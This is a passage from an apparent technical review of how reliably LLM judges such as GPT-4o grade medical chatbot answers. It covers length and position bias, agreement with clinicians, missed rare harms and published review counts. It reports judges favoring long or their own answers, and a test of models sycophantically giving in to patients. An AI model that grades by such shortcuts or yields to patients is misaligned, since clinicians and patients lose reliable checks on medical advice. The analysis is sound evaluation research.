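Such a gain could change the ranking of models with close scores. On the short scenarios, the models in second, third and fourth place were within 0.011 of each other, equivalent to about 190 extra characters. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted every answer to a common length, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro dropped from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3. But the overall order changed little, and on the laboratory cases it did not change at all.

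The experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect than the rankings of physicians' questions, because the researchers controlled the instruction. But as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction affected the content of the answers as well as their length. A model asked for detail may state a guideline or recommend a follow-up test that it would otherwise omit.

Much of the gain may therefore have been deserved. The physicians set the points without considering how long an answer was expected to be, and they did not let the same medical claim earn points twice within a case. Repeating a warning in different words should therefore earn nothing extra if the judge applies the list correctly. On 1,296 individual points, the judge agreed with the majority of three physicians (kappa 0.86) about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

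That check covered only DeepSeek's answers to laboratory cases. It doesn't show whether the judge became more lenient as answers grew longer. Testing this would require physicians to grade the concise and detailed versions separately. If the judge gave credit for more points that were missing from the detailed versions, that part of the gain would be bias.

### Length in pairwise tests

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of length when GPT-4 judges pairs of medical answers. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that only one of the 49 studies they reviewed had tested length bias, and their table does not show which one.

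The closest substitute for medical evidence is a study by Soumik that used general questions. In some pairs, the longer answer contained filler. In others, Soumik had cut the shorter answer off, so the longer one was more complete. On the filler pairs, where a positive score means a preference for the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04. Three other judges scored between 0.24 and 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. When the longer answer was more complete, every judge picked it at least 88% of the time.

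This suggests that GPT-4o can tell a padded answer from a complete one, at least when the difference is clear. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found very little verbosity bias when judges compared pairs under a single set of instructions, with values below 0.011 for every judge tested. Both results are evidence against the idea that every LLM judge strongly prefers the longer text.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. It compares LLM verdicts with human choices between long-form answers, focusing mostly on cases where the two disagreed. GPT-4o favoured 419 answers against the human judgment, and the researchers suggest that it may prefer long ones.

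Counting a judge's disagreements with people can suggest a length bias where there is none, because the counts depend on how often people chose the shorter answer. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the longer one in the other 300, and a judge with no length preference makes a random error on one pair in five. It will wrongly choose the longer answer 140 times and the shorter one 60 times. Dividing each count by the number of pairs in which that error was possible gives an error rate of 20% in both directions, so the judge does not favor longer answers.

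Instructions can also change which answer a judge should choose. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to rank answers to clinical questions by accuracy, relevance and conciseness, as a busy physician would. They argue that this reflects clinical needs and does not introduce a bias. GPT-4o's ratings still differed considerably from those of the human reviewers. The study had no second run without the conciseness criterion, so it can't show how much the instruction affected GPT-4o's preference for short answers.

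### When a longer medical answer is better

Rewarding length is easier to justify in medicine than in most other subjects. A safe answer often needs warnings, like the one about diuretics in the ibuprofen example, and advice on when to seek urgent care and what to do if symptoms persist. Using physicians' checklists, Zhao and colleagues found that a model asked for more detail often supplies more of what physicians want.

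Longer answers also have drawbacks. A patient may stop reading before reaching an important warning in the fourth paragraph. More statements also mean more chances for error. If each statement had an independent 99% chance of being correct, an answer with 10 statements would be entirely correct about 90% of the time, and one with 40 statements only about 67% of the time. The right length also depends on the reader, since a physician between appointments and a worried patient at home may need different amounts of explanation.

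The shuffling result shows that a judge's preference for longer answers need not come from their useful content. It doesn't refute the argument for longer answers, which usually contain more relevant information, so a judge that treats length as a sign of quality will often be right. But this shortcut fails completely when answers are paired with the wrong questions, and the judges in that study appear to have relied on it even then. The experts' scores did not follow length, which suggests that the shortcut wasn't always right for the original questions either.

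Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, but some of that gain may have been for warnings and follow-up advice. Only the preference for extra text that is useless to the patient can fairly be called bias, and nobody has yet measured how much of the gain it explains.

The test that Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose has this problem. They would accept a judge only if the correlation between its scores and answer length stayed below 0.2, which means that length would account for less than 4% of the variation in scores. They specify samples of controlled quality, which is essential because a good judge would fail the test if the longer answers really were safer and it scored them higher. A poor judge could pass if all the answers were about the same length, as they would be under a three-sentence limit.

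For pairwise verdicts, a more informative test would compare how often a judge prefers the longer answer when the added text is useful and when it is padding. Suppose one judge picks the longer ibuprofen answer 90% of the time when it adds the diuretic warning and 85% of the time when it adds only background on lisinopril. For a second judge, the figures are 80% and 30%. The first judge favors the useful warning slightly more often, but it favors padding almost as much. The second is more useful for comparing chatbots, even though it misses one warning in five.

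Clinicians would have to sort the additions into these groups, and they would not always agree. Instructions for measuring blood pressure at home are padding for a patient who has done it for years but could be useful to someone who has just started lisinopril.

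## Comparisons with the choices of clinicians

Clinicians often disagree about which of two medical answers is better, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In the benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues, two doctors compared each of the 400 pairs on the same six criteria that the LLM judges used. The doctors gave the same verdict in 1,161 of the 2,400 comparisons (48%).

### How often two doctors agree

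Part of that agreement was luck. On correctness in the first batch of 100 questions, the doctors agreed on 45% of pairs, and chance would have given 25%:

κ = (0.45 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.27

On helpfulness in the fourth batch, they agreed on 20% of pairs, compared with 19% expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.01. The table applies the same calculation to the other criteria. Rounding in the published percentages makes the last digit of each kappa uncertain.

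| Criterion | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Helpfulness | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Risk of harm | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Efficiency | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The table leaves out demographic bias, on which the doctors agreed in at least 92% of pairs but would have agreed in at least 90% by chance. Their agreement on risk of harm in the fourth batch was also close to chance, at 81% compared with an expected 82%.

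Most of the disagreements were mild. In 819 of the 1,239 disagreements (66%), one doctor picked a winner and the other called a tie. In another 172 (14%), one picked a winner and the other chose "neither", and in 110 (9%), one called a tie and the other chose "neither". The doctors picked opposite winners in only 138 cases, 6% of all cases.

The figures for chance agreement suggest that the doctors had different thresholds for a tie. If two raters use four options in the same proportions, they agree by chance at least 25% of the time. In the fourth batch, chance agreement was 19% for helpfulness and 11% for efficiency, so the two doctors must have used the options in very different proportions. One doctor might call the two ibuprofen answers a tie because both give the right advice, while the other might prefer the short one because the patient will read all of it.

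The doctors specialised in radiology and pathology, neither of which centres on advising patients about medicines, so family doctors might have agreed more. But agreement was also modest in *MedSonor* (2026), an evaluation of a medical model that uses clinical audio. Six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons, and pairs of physicians made the same choice 59.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.0% to 73.8%). All six agreed on four of the 18.

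A doctor's own choices can also change. For *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, three physicians compared the same answers again after two weeks and repeated about 83% of their verdicts. A judge and a doctor are therefore likely to disagree sometimes, even if both apply the same standards.

### The judges and the doctors in the same benchmark

The two LLM judges in the benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 71% of verdicts, far more often than the doctors did. Hosseini and colleagues combined the two judges' verdicts and compared the result with the doctors' votes. They report general agreement across all batches and criteria, but say a gap remained.

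That comparison uses the total votes for each option, not an agreement rate for individual pairs. The totals can match even if a judge and a doctor disagree on most pairs. For example, if each picks the long answer in 60 of 100 pairs, they might both pick it in only 20 and disagree on the other 80. The researchers released the doctors' votes, so anyone with the judges' verdicts could calculate how often the judges and doctors agreed.

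The result would need to be interpreted carefully, because the conservative tie rule turned the judges' conflicting verdicts into ties, which would count as agreement whenever a doctor also called a tie.

### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between GPT-4 and health professionals in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, presented in random order.

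GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of overall preferences and with the psychologists on 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement to 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists.

The researchers also asked narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer or more accurate. The table gives GPT-4's agreement with the professionals under the plain prompt and the expert prompt.

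| Question type | Mental health, plain | Mental health, expert | Dietetics, plain | Dietetics, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 60% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Clarity | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 67% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Professional standards | 64% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Educational context | 60% | 70% | 55% | 45% |

Each field had about ten questions of each narrower type, so one question changes a figure by about ten percentage points. The differences between rows are therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4 judges well. Even the fall in clarity from 70% to 40% under the expert prompt is a difference of only about three questions.

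The overall figures are also less precise than they look. All are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers compared one GPT-4 verdict with one collective expert choice on each of the 25 questions. In that case, the expert prompt raised agreement by only one question in each field. The gap between GPT-4 and the professionals would also be wider than it appears, because a group's choice is easier to match than an individual's. For example, an expert who agrees with each colleague 75% of the time would match the majority of a large panel between 75% and 85% of the time.

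In the written explanations, both groups of professionals liked short, well-organised answers, while GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as clearer. The professionals also objected to dangerous content that GPT-4 overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a couple of nonspecific symptoms to tell the person what condition they probably had.

Lay people who judged the same answers agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. They report a highly significant difference between lay people and professionals, presumably because they counted individual votes. But with 25 questions in each field, the difference between 20 matches and 15 could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a GPT-4 verdict may be a better guide to which answer patients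 will like than to which one a professional would give them.

### Matching at least one of four experts

*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) reports much higher agreement. GPT-4 Turbo compared 246 pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and consultations, written by Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Four medical experts judged the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's verdict matched at least one expert's 83.06% of the time.

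Matching at least one of the four experts is an easy standard when the experts disagree. For each pair, the judge could choose the first summary, the second or a tie. A judge that ignored the summaries and chose at random would meet the standard a third of the time if all four experts had chosen the same option, two thirds of the time if they had split between two options, and every time if each option had at least one vote.

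All four experts agreed on only 19.2% of pairs, and three of the four agreed on another 34.8%. On the remaining 46%, their choices were split across two or three options. Random verdicts would therefore match at least one expert on between 60% and 76% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 83%, which is better than chance but not far above the top of that range. Adding more experts would raise the figure even if the judge did not improve.

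GPT-4 Turbo matched the experts' majority verdict only about 51% of the time. Its agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 42 pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo agreed with none of the experts. It declared a tie in 35, and in the other seven it picked a summary that no expert preferred, often because it missed a subtle clinical difference. Some of the ties probably came from the conservative tie rule, since the order of the summaries affected about a quarter of all verdicts.

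A fairer test in the same study left out one expert at a time and used the majority choice of the other three as the reference. GPT-4 Turbo matched the majority 47.0% of the time on average, and the expert left out matched it 45.1% of the time. By this measure GPT-4 Turbo did as well as a medical expert, but the experts agreed little with one another, with average kappas between 0.04 and 0.24 on the five sets of summaries.

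Like Szymanski and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were close to lay opinion. On the three simpler sets, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the joint verdict of two people without medical training 64% of the time, and with the experts' majority verdict 51% of the time. The lay pair, like GPT-4 Turbo, tended to favour fluent or detailed summaries, while the experts gave more weight to clinical accuracy.

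### GPT-4o as a fifth evaluator

CLEVER used GPT-4o as a fifth evaluator alongside four medical professionals. GPT-4o ranked the output of three models on tasks such as summarising patients' notes and answering medical questions. The models were GPT-4o itself and two medical models made by John Snow Labs, the company behind the study.

The paper shows a considerable gap between GPT-4o's ratings and the professionals', but only in a chart, without an agreement rate. Its two explanations are hard to reconcile. One is that GPT-4o may have recognised and favoured its own answers, and the other is that it preferred the company's smaller model because the prompt asked for concise answers.

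The paper acknowledges that the company may have trained its models to be brief. The instruction to reward conciseness would then give those models an advantage, so the comparison is a poor test of whether GPT-4o shares physicians' preferences by default.

The professionals are also not a fully independent reference, because the company paid them. The paper describes them as employees in one place and as external contractors in another. They did not know which model had written each answer, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

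The physicians also agreed poorly with each other on factuality. When they compared the smaller medical model with GPT-4o, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the statistic. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. GPT-4o's ratings may therefore have differed from the physicians' ratings no more than those differed from each other.

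### Newer judges that score answers separately

Larger comparisons from 2026 mostly use newer judges and pointwise scoring. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judges on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The judges and six clinicians scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria.

The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score almost certainly lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best and was equivalent on four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 was equivalent on two and harsher than the clinicians on eight, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than them on eight. Combining judges, with weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores, raised the best result to five criteria.

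These results apply more to scores than to pairwise verdicts, because a judge can be strict overall without changing which answer it prefers. The same study found that longer answers raised the clinicians' and GPT-5's scores only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.20 for both for each standard deviation of length. The ratio for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.38.

Agreement was much higher in a German study with narrower questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used flashcards that medical students study for their state examination. Ten physicians, given reference answers, marked short answers by five models as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten marked, the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61.

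The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.69, while GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.62. For comparison, Philipp and colleagues measured each physician's agreement with the consensus of the other nine, which gave a kappa of 0.71. Gemini 3 Flash therefore agreed with the consensus almost as well as a typical physician did.

The judges and the physicians differed more in how often they abstained. Both could abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 judgments each. A pairwise study that offers only "first", "second" and "tie" would hide this difference because judges couldn't abstain.

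### Agreeing as well as another doctor

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by arguing that it agrees with doctors as well as doctors agree with each other. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, reports that several have met or exceeded the average agreement between clinicians. The argument is strong because a researcher who would accept one more doctor as a grader has little reason to reject a judge whose verdicts can't be told apart from a doctor's. It would also be unfair to expect a judge to agree with two doctors who contradict each other.

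But the standard can be very low. A judge that picked one of four options at random would match any doctor 25% of the time. On helpfulness in the fourth batch of Hosseini and colleagues' benchmark, the two doctors matched each other only 20% of the time, so the random judge would meet the standard. The problem is milder in Chen and colleagues' result for GPT-4 Turbo, where a judge had to agree with the experts on less than half of the pairs to match them as well as another expert did.

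A judge can also match clinicians on one criterion and fall short on another. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an LLM judge and two eye doctors rated 640 answers to patients' questions. On accuracy, the judge's kappa with the senior doctor was 0.79, higher than the 0.66 between the two doctors. On completeness, it was 0.44, lower than the 0.57 between the doctors. Such a judge would be reliable at spotting false statements but worse at noticing a missing warning, such as the one about diuretics in the ibuprofen example.

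The result can also depend on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested judges on five sets of clinical cases, and no unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement on all five. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue for checking a judge against physicians separately on each criterion. An overall agreement rate could hide a failure on the criterion under study.

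The most serious weakness of the argument is that an agreement rate ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose the long answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs and the short one in the other 50. Each doctor makes 20 mistakes, ten in each direction, and the doctors' mistakes are independent. Two doctors then agree on 68% of pairs:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose a judge also makes 20 mistakes, independently of the doctors, but always in favour of the long answer. It agrees with each doctor on 68% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.36, the same as between the doctors. Yet the long answers win 50% of pairs by the doctors' verdicts and 70% by the judge's. A study that used this judge would report a clear win for the chatbot with longer answers, even though the judge had passed the test of agreement with doctors.

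Sorting the disagreements between the judge and doctors by which answer each favoured would reveal the judge's bias towards long answers. Comparing the judge with the majority of a large panel would not, because the judge and a single doctor would each match the majority on 80% of pairs. The judge and a doctor would disagree on 32 pairs on average, and the judge would favour the long answer in 26 of them. Two doctors would also disagree on 32 pairs, but each would favour the long answer in 16.

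### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three doctors are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, their majority is wrong on only 10.4%. The majority of three LLM judges with the same error rate is still wrong on 20% if they all make the same mistakes, even though they agree perfectly.

Real LLM judges fall between these extremes, but the Rwandan results suggest that they have a good deal in common. The average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of LLM judges, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, and only 0.22 between an LLM judge and a clinician. Because the LLM judges agreed more with each other than with the clinicians, their agreement is poor evidence that they were right.

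In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two clinicians decided whether models had responded appropriately on 50 items. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few items, but adding another lenient judge would not have closed it.

Doctors can also share errors, for example if they trained under the same outdated guideline, so a panel from one hospital may agree without being right. Williams and colleagues found that clinicians gave higher scores to answers written by other clinicians (odds ratio 2.65). Those answers may have been better, or the clinicians may have preferred a familiar style. Agreement with doctors is the best available check on a judge, but it cannot settle questions on which the doctors may be biased.

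### Rare harms

LLM judges can also agree closely with clinicians overall but miss every case of a rare kind of answer. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three LLM judges, including GPT-4o mini, agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about which models had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But one physician labelled 5 of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other labelled 10, while the panel's majority verdict was never avoidance.

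The judges in the Rwandan study similarly tended to miss demographic bias. Virtually all of them gave almost every answer a perfect score on that criterion, although some of the clinicians saw a problem. Most answers probably had no such bias, so a judge could score this way and still agree with the clinicians most of the time.

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. Their system also checked summaries for factual errors, and on 100 summaries of patients' questions it was 93% accurate. Only ten of the summaries contained an error. The system caught three of these, missed seven, and raised no false alarms. The paper reports a sensitivity of 65%, which is the average of 30% for the summaries with errors and 100% for those without.

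A judge's overall rate of agreement with clinicians can conceal rare but dangerous errors. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 pairs, one answer tells a patient with kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe. A judge that prefers the dangerous answer in all 10 loses only one percentage point of agreement with clinicians. Ordinary disagreements about ties in the other 990 pairs would easily hide that loss.

*Artificial Authority* lists the shortage of high-harm examples as one limit on what judges' agreement with clinicians can prove. If 1% of pairs were high-harm, finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about 10,000 comparisons. Researchers would do better to select or write dangerous answers deliberately, have clinicians confirm the danger, and report separately how often the judge rejects them. Ten examples would be too few, because a judge that rejected all ten dangerous answers could still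 have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

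## What reviews of published medical studies show

The swap tests, length studies and comparisons with clinicians come mostly from researchers studying the judge itself, but many other medical studies just use a judge as a tool. Two scoping reviews from spring 2026, which map the published work on a subject without pooling its results, counted how often researchers check the judge they use.

### Forty-nine studies in the MedJUDGE review

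In April 2026, Li, Akhtar and colleagues published their review together with MedJUDGE, a framework that includes their proposed limits for position and length bias. They searched six medical and computing databases for work from January 2020 to January 2026 and found 12,379 records, which fell to 11,727 after they removed duplicates. A keyword filter removed 94% of these before reviewers screened any titles. Reviewers narrowed the remaining 721 to 33 studies and added 16 more from outside the databases, mainly by following citations.

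| Feature | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Used a GPT-family judge | 36 |
| Used only GPT-family judges | 27 |
| Used pairwise comparison | 7 |
| Tested position bias | 3 |
| Tested self-preference | 2 |
| Tested length bias | 1 |
| Had no human validators | 13 |

Three of the 49 studies tested for position bias, but most of the studies had little reason to. In 42 of them, the judge mainly scored answers one at a time, so there was no second answer to swap. If all three tests came from the seven studies that compared answers in pairs, then 43% of those seven tested for position bias; otherwise the rate was lower.

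Length bias can affect scores as well as pairwise verdicts, so all 49 studies had reason to test for it, but only one did. This makes the gap in testing clearer for length bias than for position bias.

The count of 13 studies without human validators may be too high. In the review's list of studies, seven of the 13 have "not specified" in the column for human experts. Some of those researchers may have consulted clinicians without reporting it, so the number of studies with no human check could be as low as six.

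Not all of the other 36 studies compared the judge with clinicians. Li, Akhtar and colleagues counted any human involvement, including experts who wrote reference answers or reviewed a sample of the judge's output afterwards. Neither task gives an agreement rate for individual verdicts. The median number of experts in these studies was three.

In one of the seven pairwise studies, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained a model for health communication in Vietnamese, and their judge rated it better in 89.5% of comparisons. According to the review, two people helped with the data, but nobody validated the judge.

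Only 20% of the studies reported the judge's model version, according to a chart in the supplement, so few of them would be easy to repeat.

The counts are approximate. The main table lists three studies (6.1%) that tested position bias, but a supplementary chart shows 8.2%, which would be four studies. Two entries by Croxford and colleagues list the same number of physicians and agreement score, so they may be a preprint and the published version of one study. Errors of this size don't change the overall findings, but a difference of one or two studies between categories means little.

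### A second review with 134 studies

Li, Li and colleagues published their review a month later. Their search ran to the end of February 2026 and found only 541 records, but they included 134 studies, nearly three times as many as the MedJUDGE review.

Much of the difference comes from the search terms. Li, Akhtar and colleagues searched for any language model together with any form of the word "evaluate", a search that mostly finds studies that evaluate a model rather than use one as a judge. Li, Li and colleagues required a phrase such as "LLM as a judge" or "GPT as a judge" in the title or abstract, so a much larger share of their records was relevant.

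The larger review also searched arXiv, a preprint server where much AI research first appears, and found 46 of its 134 studies there. The MedJUDGE team's six databases did not include arXiv, so preprints could enter their sample only through the additional search. The extra month also mattered because the field was growing so fast. The larger review has 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

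The samples overlap, so their counts can't be added together. The benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues, for example, is in both.

OpenAI's models were also the most common judges in the larger sample, appearing in 90 of the 134 studies (67%). Of these, 34 used GPT-4o, 17 used GPT-4o-mini and 11 used GPT-4.1. Google's models appeared in 35 studies and Anthropic's in 27, often alongside a judge from another company. The GPT-4 family was therefore still widely used well after newer models became available, although some of the experiments probably took place long before publication.

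Li, Li and colleagues used the category "calibration" for swapping or randomising the order of answers, adjusting scores and checking whether a judge favours longer answers or its own. They recorded it in 8 of the 134 studies (6%), but did not count tests of position and length bias separately. By comparison, 132 studies used prompt engineering, such as writing scoring criteria into the judge's instructions.

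### What the agreement figures represent

Li, Li and colleagues concluded that judges often show moderate to strong alignment with experts. They based this on three small groups of studies:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with expert scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These groups include at most 36 of the 134 studies, or 27%, and fewer if any study appears in more than one group. The medians cover only judges that were compared with experts. They may also be too favourable, since researchers who find poor agreement have a reason to change the judge before publishing or to leave the figure out.

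The agreement rate depends as much on the choice of reference as on the choice of study. The review cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which agreement fell from 83% to 51% when the reference was the experts' majority instead of any one expert. The lowest agreement rate in the review's chart is 66%, so if this study is one of the 13, the review must have used the 83% figure.

Most of the highest values come from tasks with narrow criteria. A panel of four judges reached an agreement rate of 0.96 when scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, while a study of mental-health counselling reached 0.73. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 with experts on the quality of medical images, but a correlation of only 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. Kappa and correlation are different measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a good result on images doesn't guarantee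 a good result on advice.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern, with agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as checking documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges mix several statistics, so they are only a rough guide. Choosing between two plausible answers to a patient's question is closer to complex reasoning, and the review also puts Szymanski and colleagues' study of dietitians and psychologists in that group.

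Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. In one study in the larger review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. A judge validated on mostly correct material may therefore be much worse at catching errors.

### Two medical models from 2023

In two early papers, researchers used GPT judges to promote their medical models. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaCare*, trained versions of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 medical instructions and answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, built a Chinese model for medical consultations from answers by ChatGPT and by doctors. Both evaluations are dated, since their judges have long been superseded. The table is based on the main text of each paper.

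| | AlpaCare | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-3.5-turbo, then Claude 2 as a check | "GPT-4", with no dated version |
| Order swapped | Yes, every pair | No swap described |
| Answer lengths | Only a limit of 1,024 tokens | Not given |
| Human check | Three medical students, 100 questions | Physicians, on anonymised answers |

The main judge of AlpaCare's answers was GPT-4's predecessor, which did much worse than GPT-4 in the swap and padding tests by Zheng and colleagues. This judge compared AlpaCare's answers with those of four commercial models, including GPT-4. On 1,000 patients' questions from the website iCliniq, AlpaCare's average win rate was 53.6%, which, if the verdicts are right, makes a small open model roughly equal to the commercial ones.

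With Claude 2 as the judge, AlpaCare's win rate on the same questions fell to 38.8%. It still beat the other LLaMA-based models, but its lead over the best of them shrank from 24 percentage points to 12. A general preference for the commercial models' answers would not easily explain this, because three of the five rivals scored higher when Claude 2 was the judge than when GPT-3.5-turbo was.

Self-preference is a plausible explanation, because the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, had also written the answers that AlpaCare was trained to imitate. Zhang, Tian and colleagues added the second judge because they were concerned about this kind of bias.

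Length may also have contributed. In a published example about tiredness and hair loss, AlpaCare's answer has about 155 words, and the answer from PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, has about 95. One example can't establish a pattern, and AlpaCare's answer also names specific conditions that the shorter one leaves out.

The medical students compared AlpaCare only with PMC-LLaMA, using the larger version of each. They preferred AlpaCare on 54% of the questions for correctness and 69% for helpfulness. Their definition of helpfulness included being concise, so extra length alone is unlikely to explain the helpfulness result. These results support the claim that AlpaCare was better than a rival open model, but not that it was close to GPT-4.

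In the HuatuoGPT evaluation, GPT-4 compared two answers side by side and then scored each one. On 100 single questions, HuatuoGPT averaged 7.73 and ChatGPT 7.64. HuatuoGPT scored higher on five of the ten question types and lower on the other five. Wang and colleagues found that same month that answer order strongly affected GPT-4's scores, so a lead of 0.09 points is too small to interpret without also scoring the answers in reverse order.

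The scores also depended on which model's answer was in the other half of the pair. HuatuoGPT averaged 8.68 when paired with BenTsao, a weak medical model, but only 7.06 when paired with GPT-4. The questions were the same, and HuatuoGPT's answers presumably were too, so a score given in a pair should not be read as a grade for that answer alone.

The physicians broadly confirmed GPT-4's ranking. They preferred HuatuoGPT to BenTsao every time and were almost evenly split between HuatuoGPT and ChatGPT (52% to 48%), a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 questions. But they preferred HuatuoGPT to GPT-4 in only 10.5% of comparisons. The judge's average scores, 8.26 for GPT-4 and 7.06 for HuatuoGPT, had suggested a much smaller gap.

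### What a count of checks can measure

Neither of these papers is among the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review. Their titles and abstracts also lack phrases such as "LLM as a judge", so the search by Li, Li and colleagues would have missed them. Such searches may often miss papers that use a judge only to show that a new model is good. If their authors check the judge less often than researchers who write about judging, the reviews overestimate how common checks are.

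A review can show how often researchers report checking for position or length bias, and the low numbers are good evidence that readers usually can't tell whether the order or length of the answers affected a medical result. But researchers may have run tests they didn't report, and a judge that nobody tested may have had little bias.

When researchers do not test for position bias, its size in their study is unknown. As the worked example showed, the same order effect can raise a chatbot's win rate, lower it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how the researchers arranged the answers. If a reviewer read one study of each kind and none mentioned answer order, the reviewer would record the same missing test for all three.

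Results from the studies that tested for position bias can't show how much it affected the studies that didn't. Applying the 17% conflict rate from Hosseini and colleagues to the untested studies, for example, would assume that they resembled that study in everything that affects position bias.

Counting checks also doesn't show which ones mattered. AlpaCare's evaluation included an order swap, yet its win rate fell by almost 15 points with a different judge. HuatuoGPT's evaluation reported no swap, but the physicians ranked the models in much the same order as GPT-4 did. To measure the bias in an older study, researchers would need its original answers and verdicts and a record of which answer came first in each prompt.

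## Tests of corrections for order and length

Researchers have tested most of the proposed corrections for order and length, but usually on general questions and often without a GPT-4 judge. The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt.

### Telling the judge to ignore order

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers requires no extra calls, but the medical evidence for this approach is discouraging. Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet such an instruction, and the models still changed 17% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. The rate might have been higher without the instruction.

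*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a warning, using three newer judges and no medical questions. The researchers gave each judge 500 pairs of answers in both orders. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The researchers also tried a self-critique, in which the judge reviews its verdict for position bias and then decides again. The table gives position consistency.

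| Judge | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The warning helped two judges slightly and may have hurt Claude. Three measurements of Claude's consistency after self-critique ranged from 91.2% to 92.6%, so a change of one or two points could be noise.

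Self-critique helped Claude and Gemma but not gpt-oss-120b, and it requires extra calls for every verdict. Researchers would do better to use those calls to judge the answers in swapped order, which also measures the order effect.

On school mathematics problems, a warning about length changed each judge's share of correct verdicts by about one percentage point or less. Self-critique raised Gemma's share from 76.4% to 91.6% and the other judges' shares by less than five points. A judge can check a mathematical answer by working through it, but has no equally simple way to check whether a paragraph of medical advice was worth including.

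### Judging both orders

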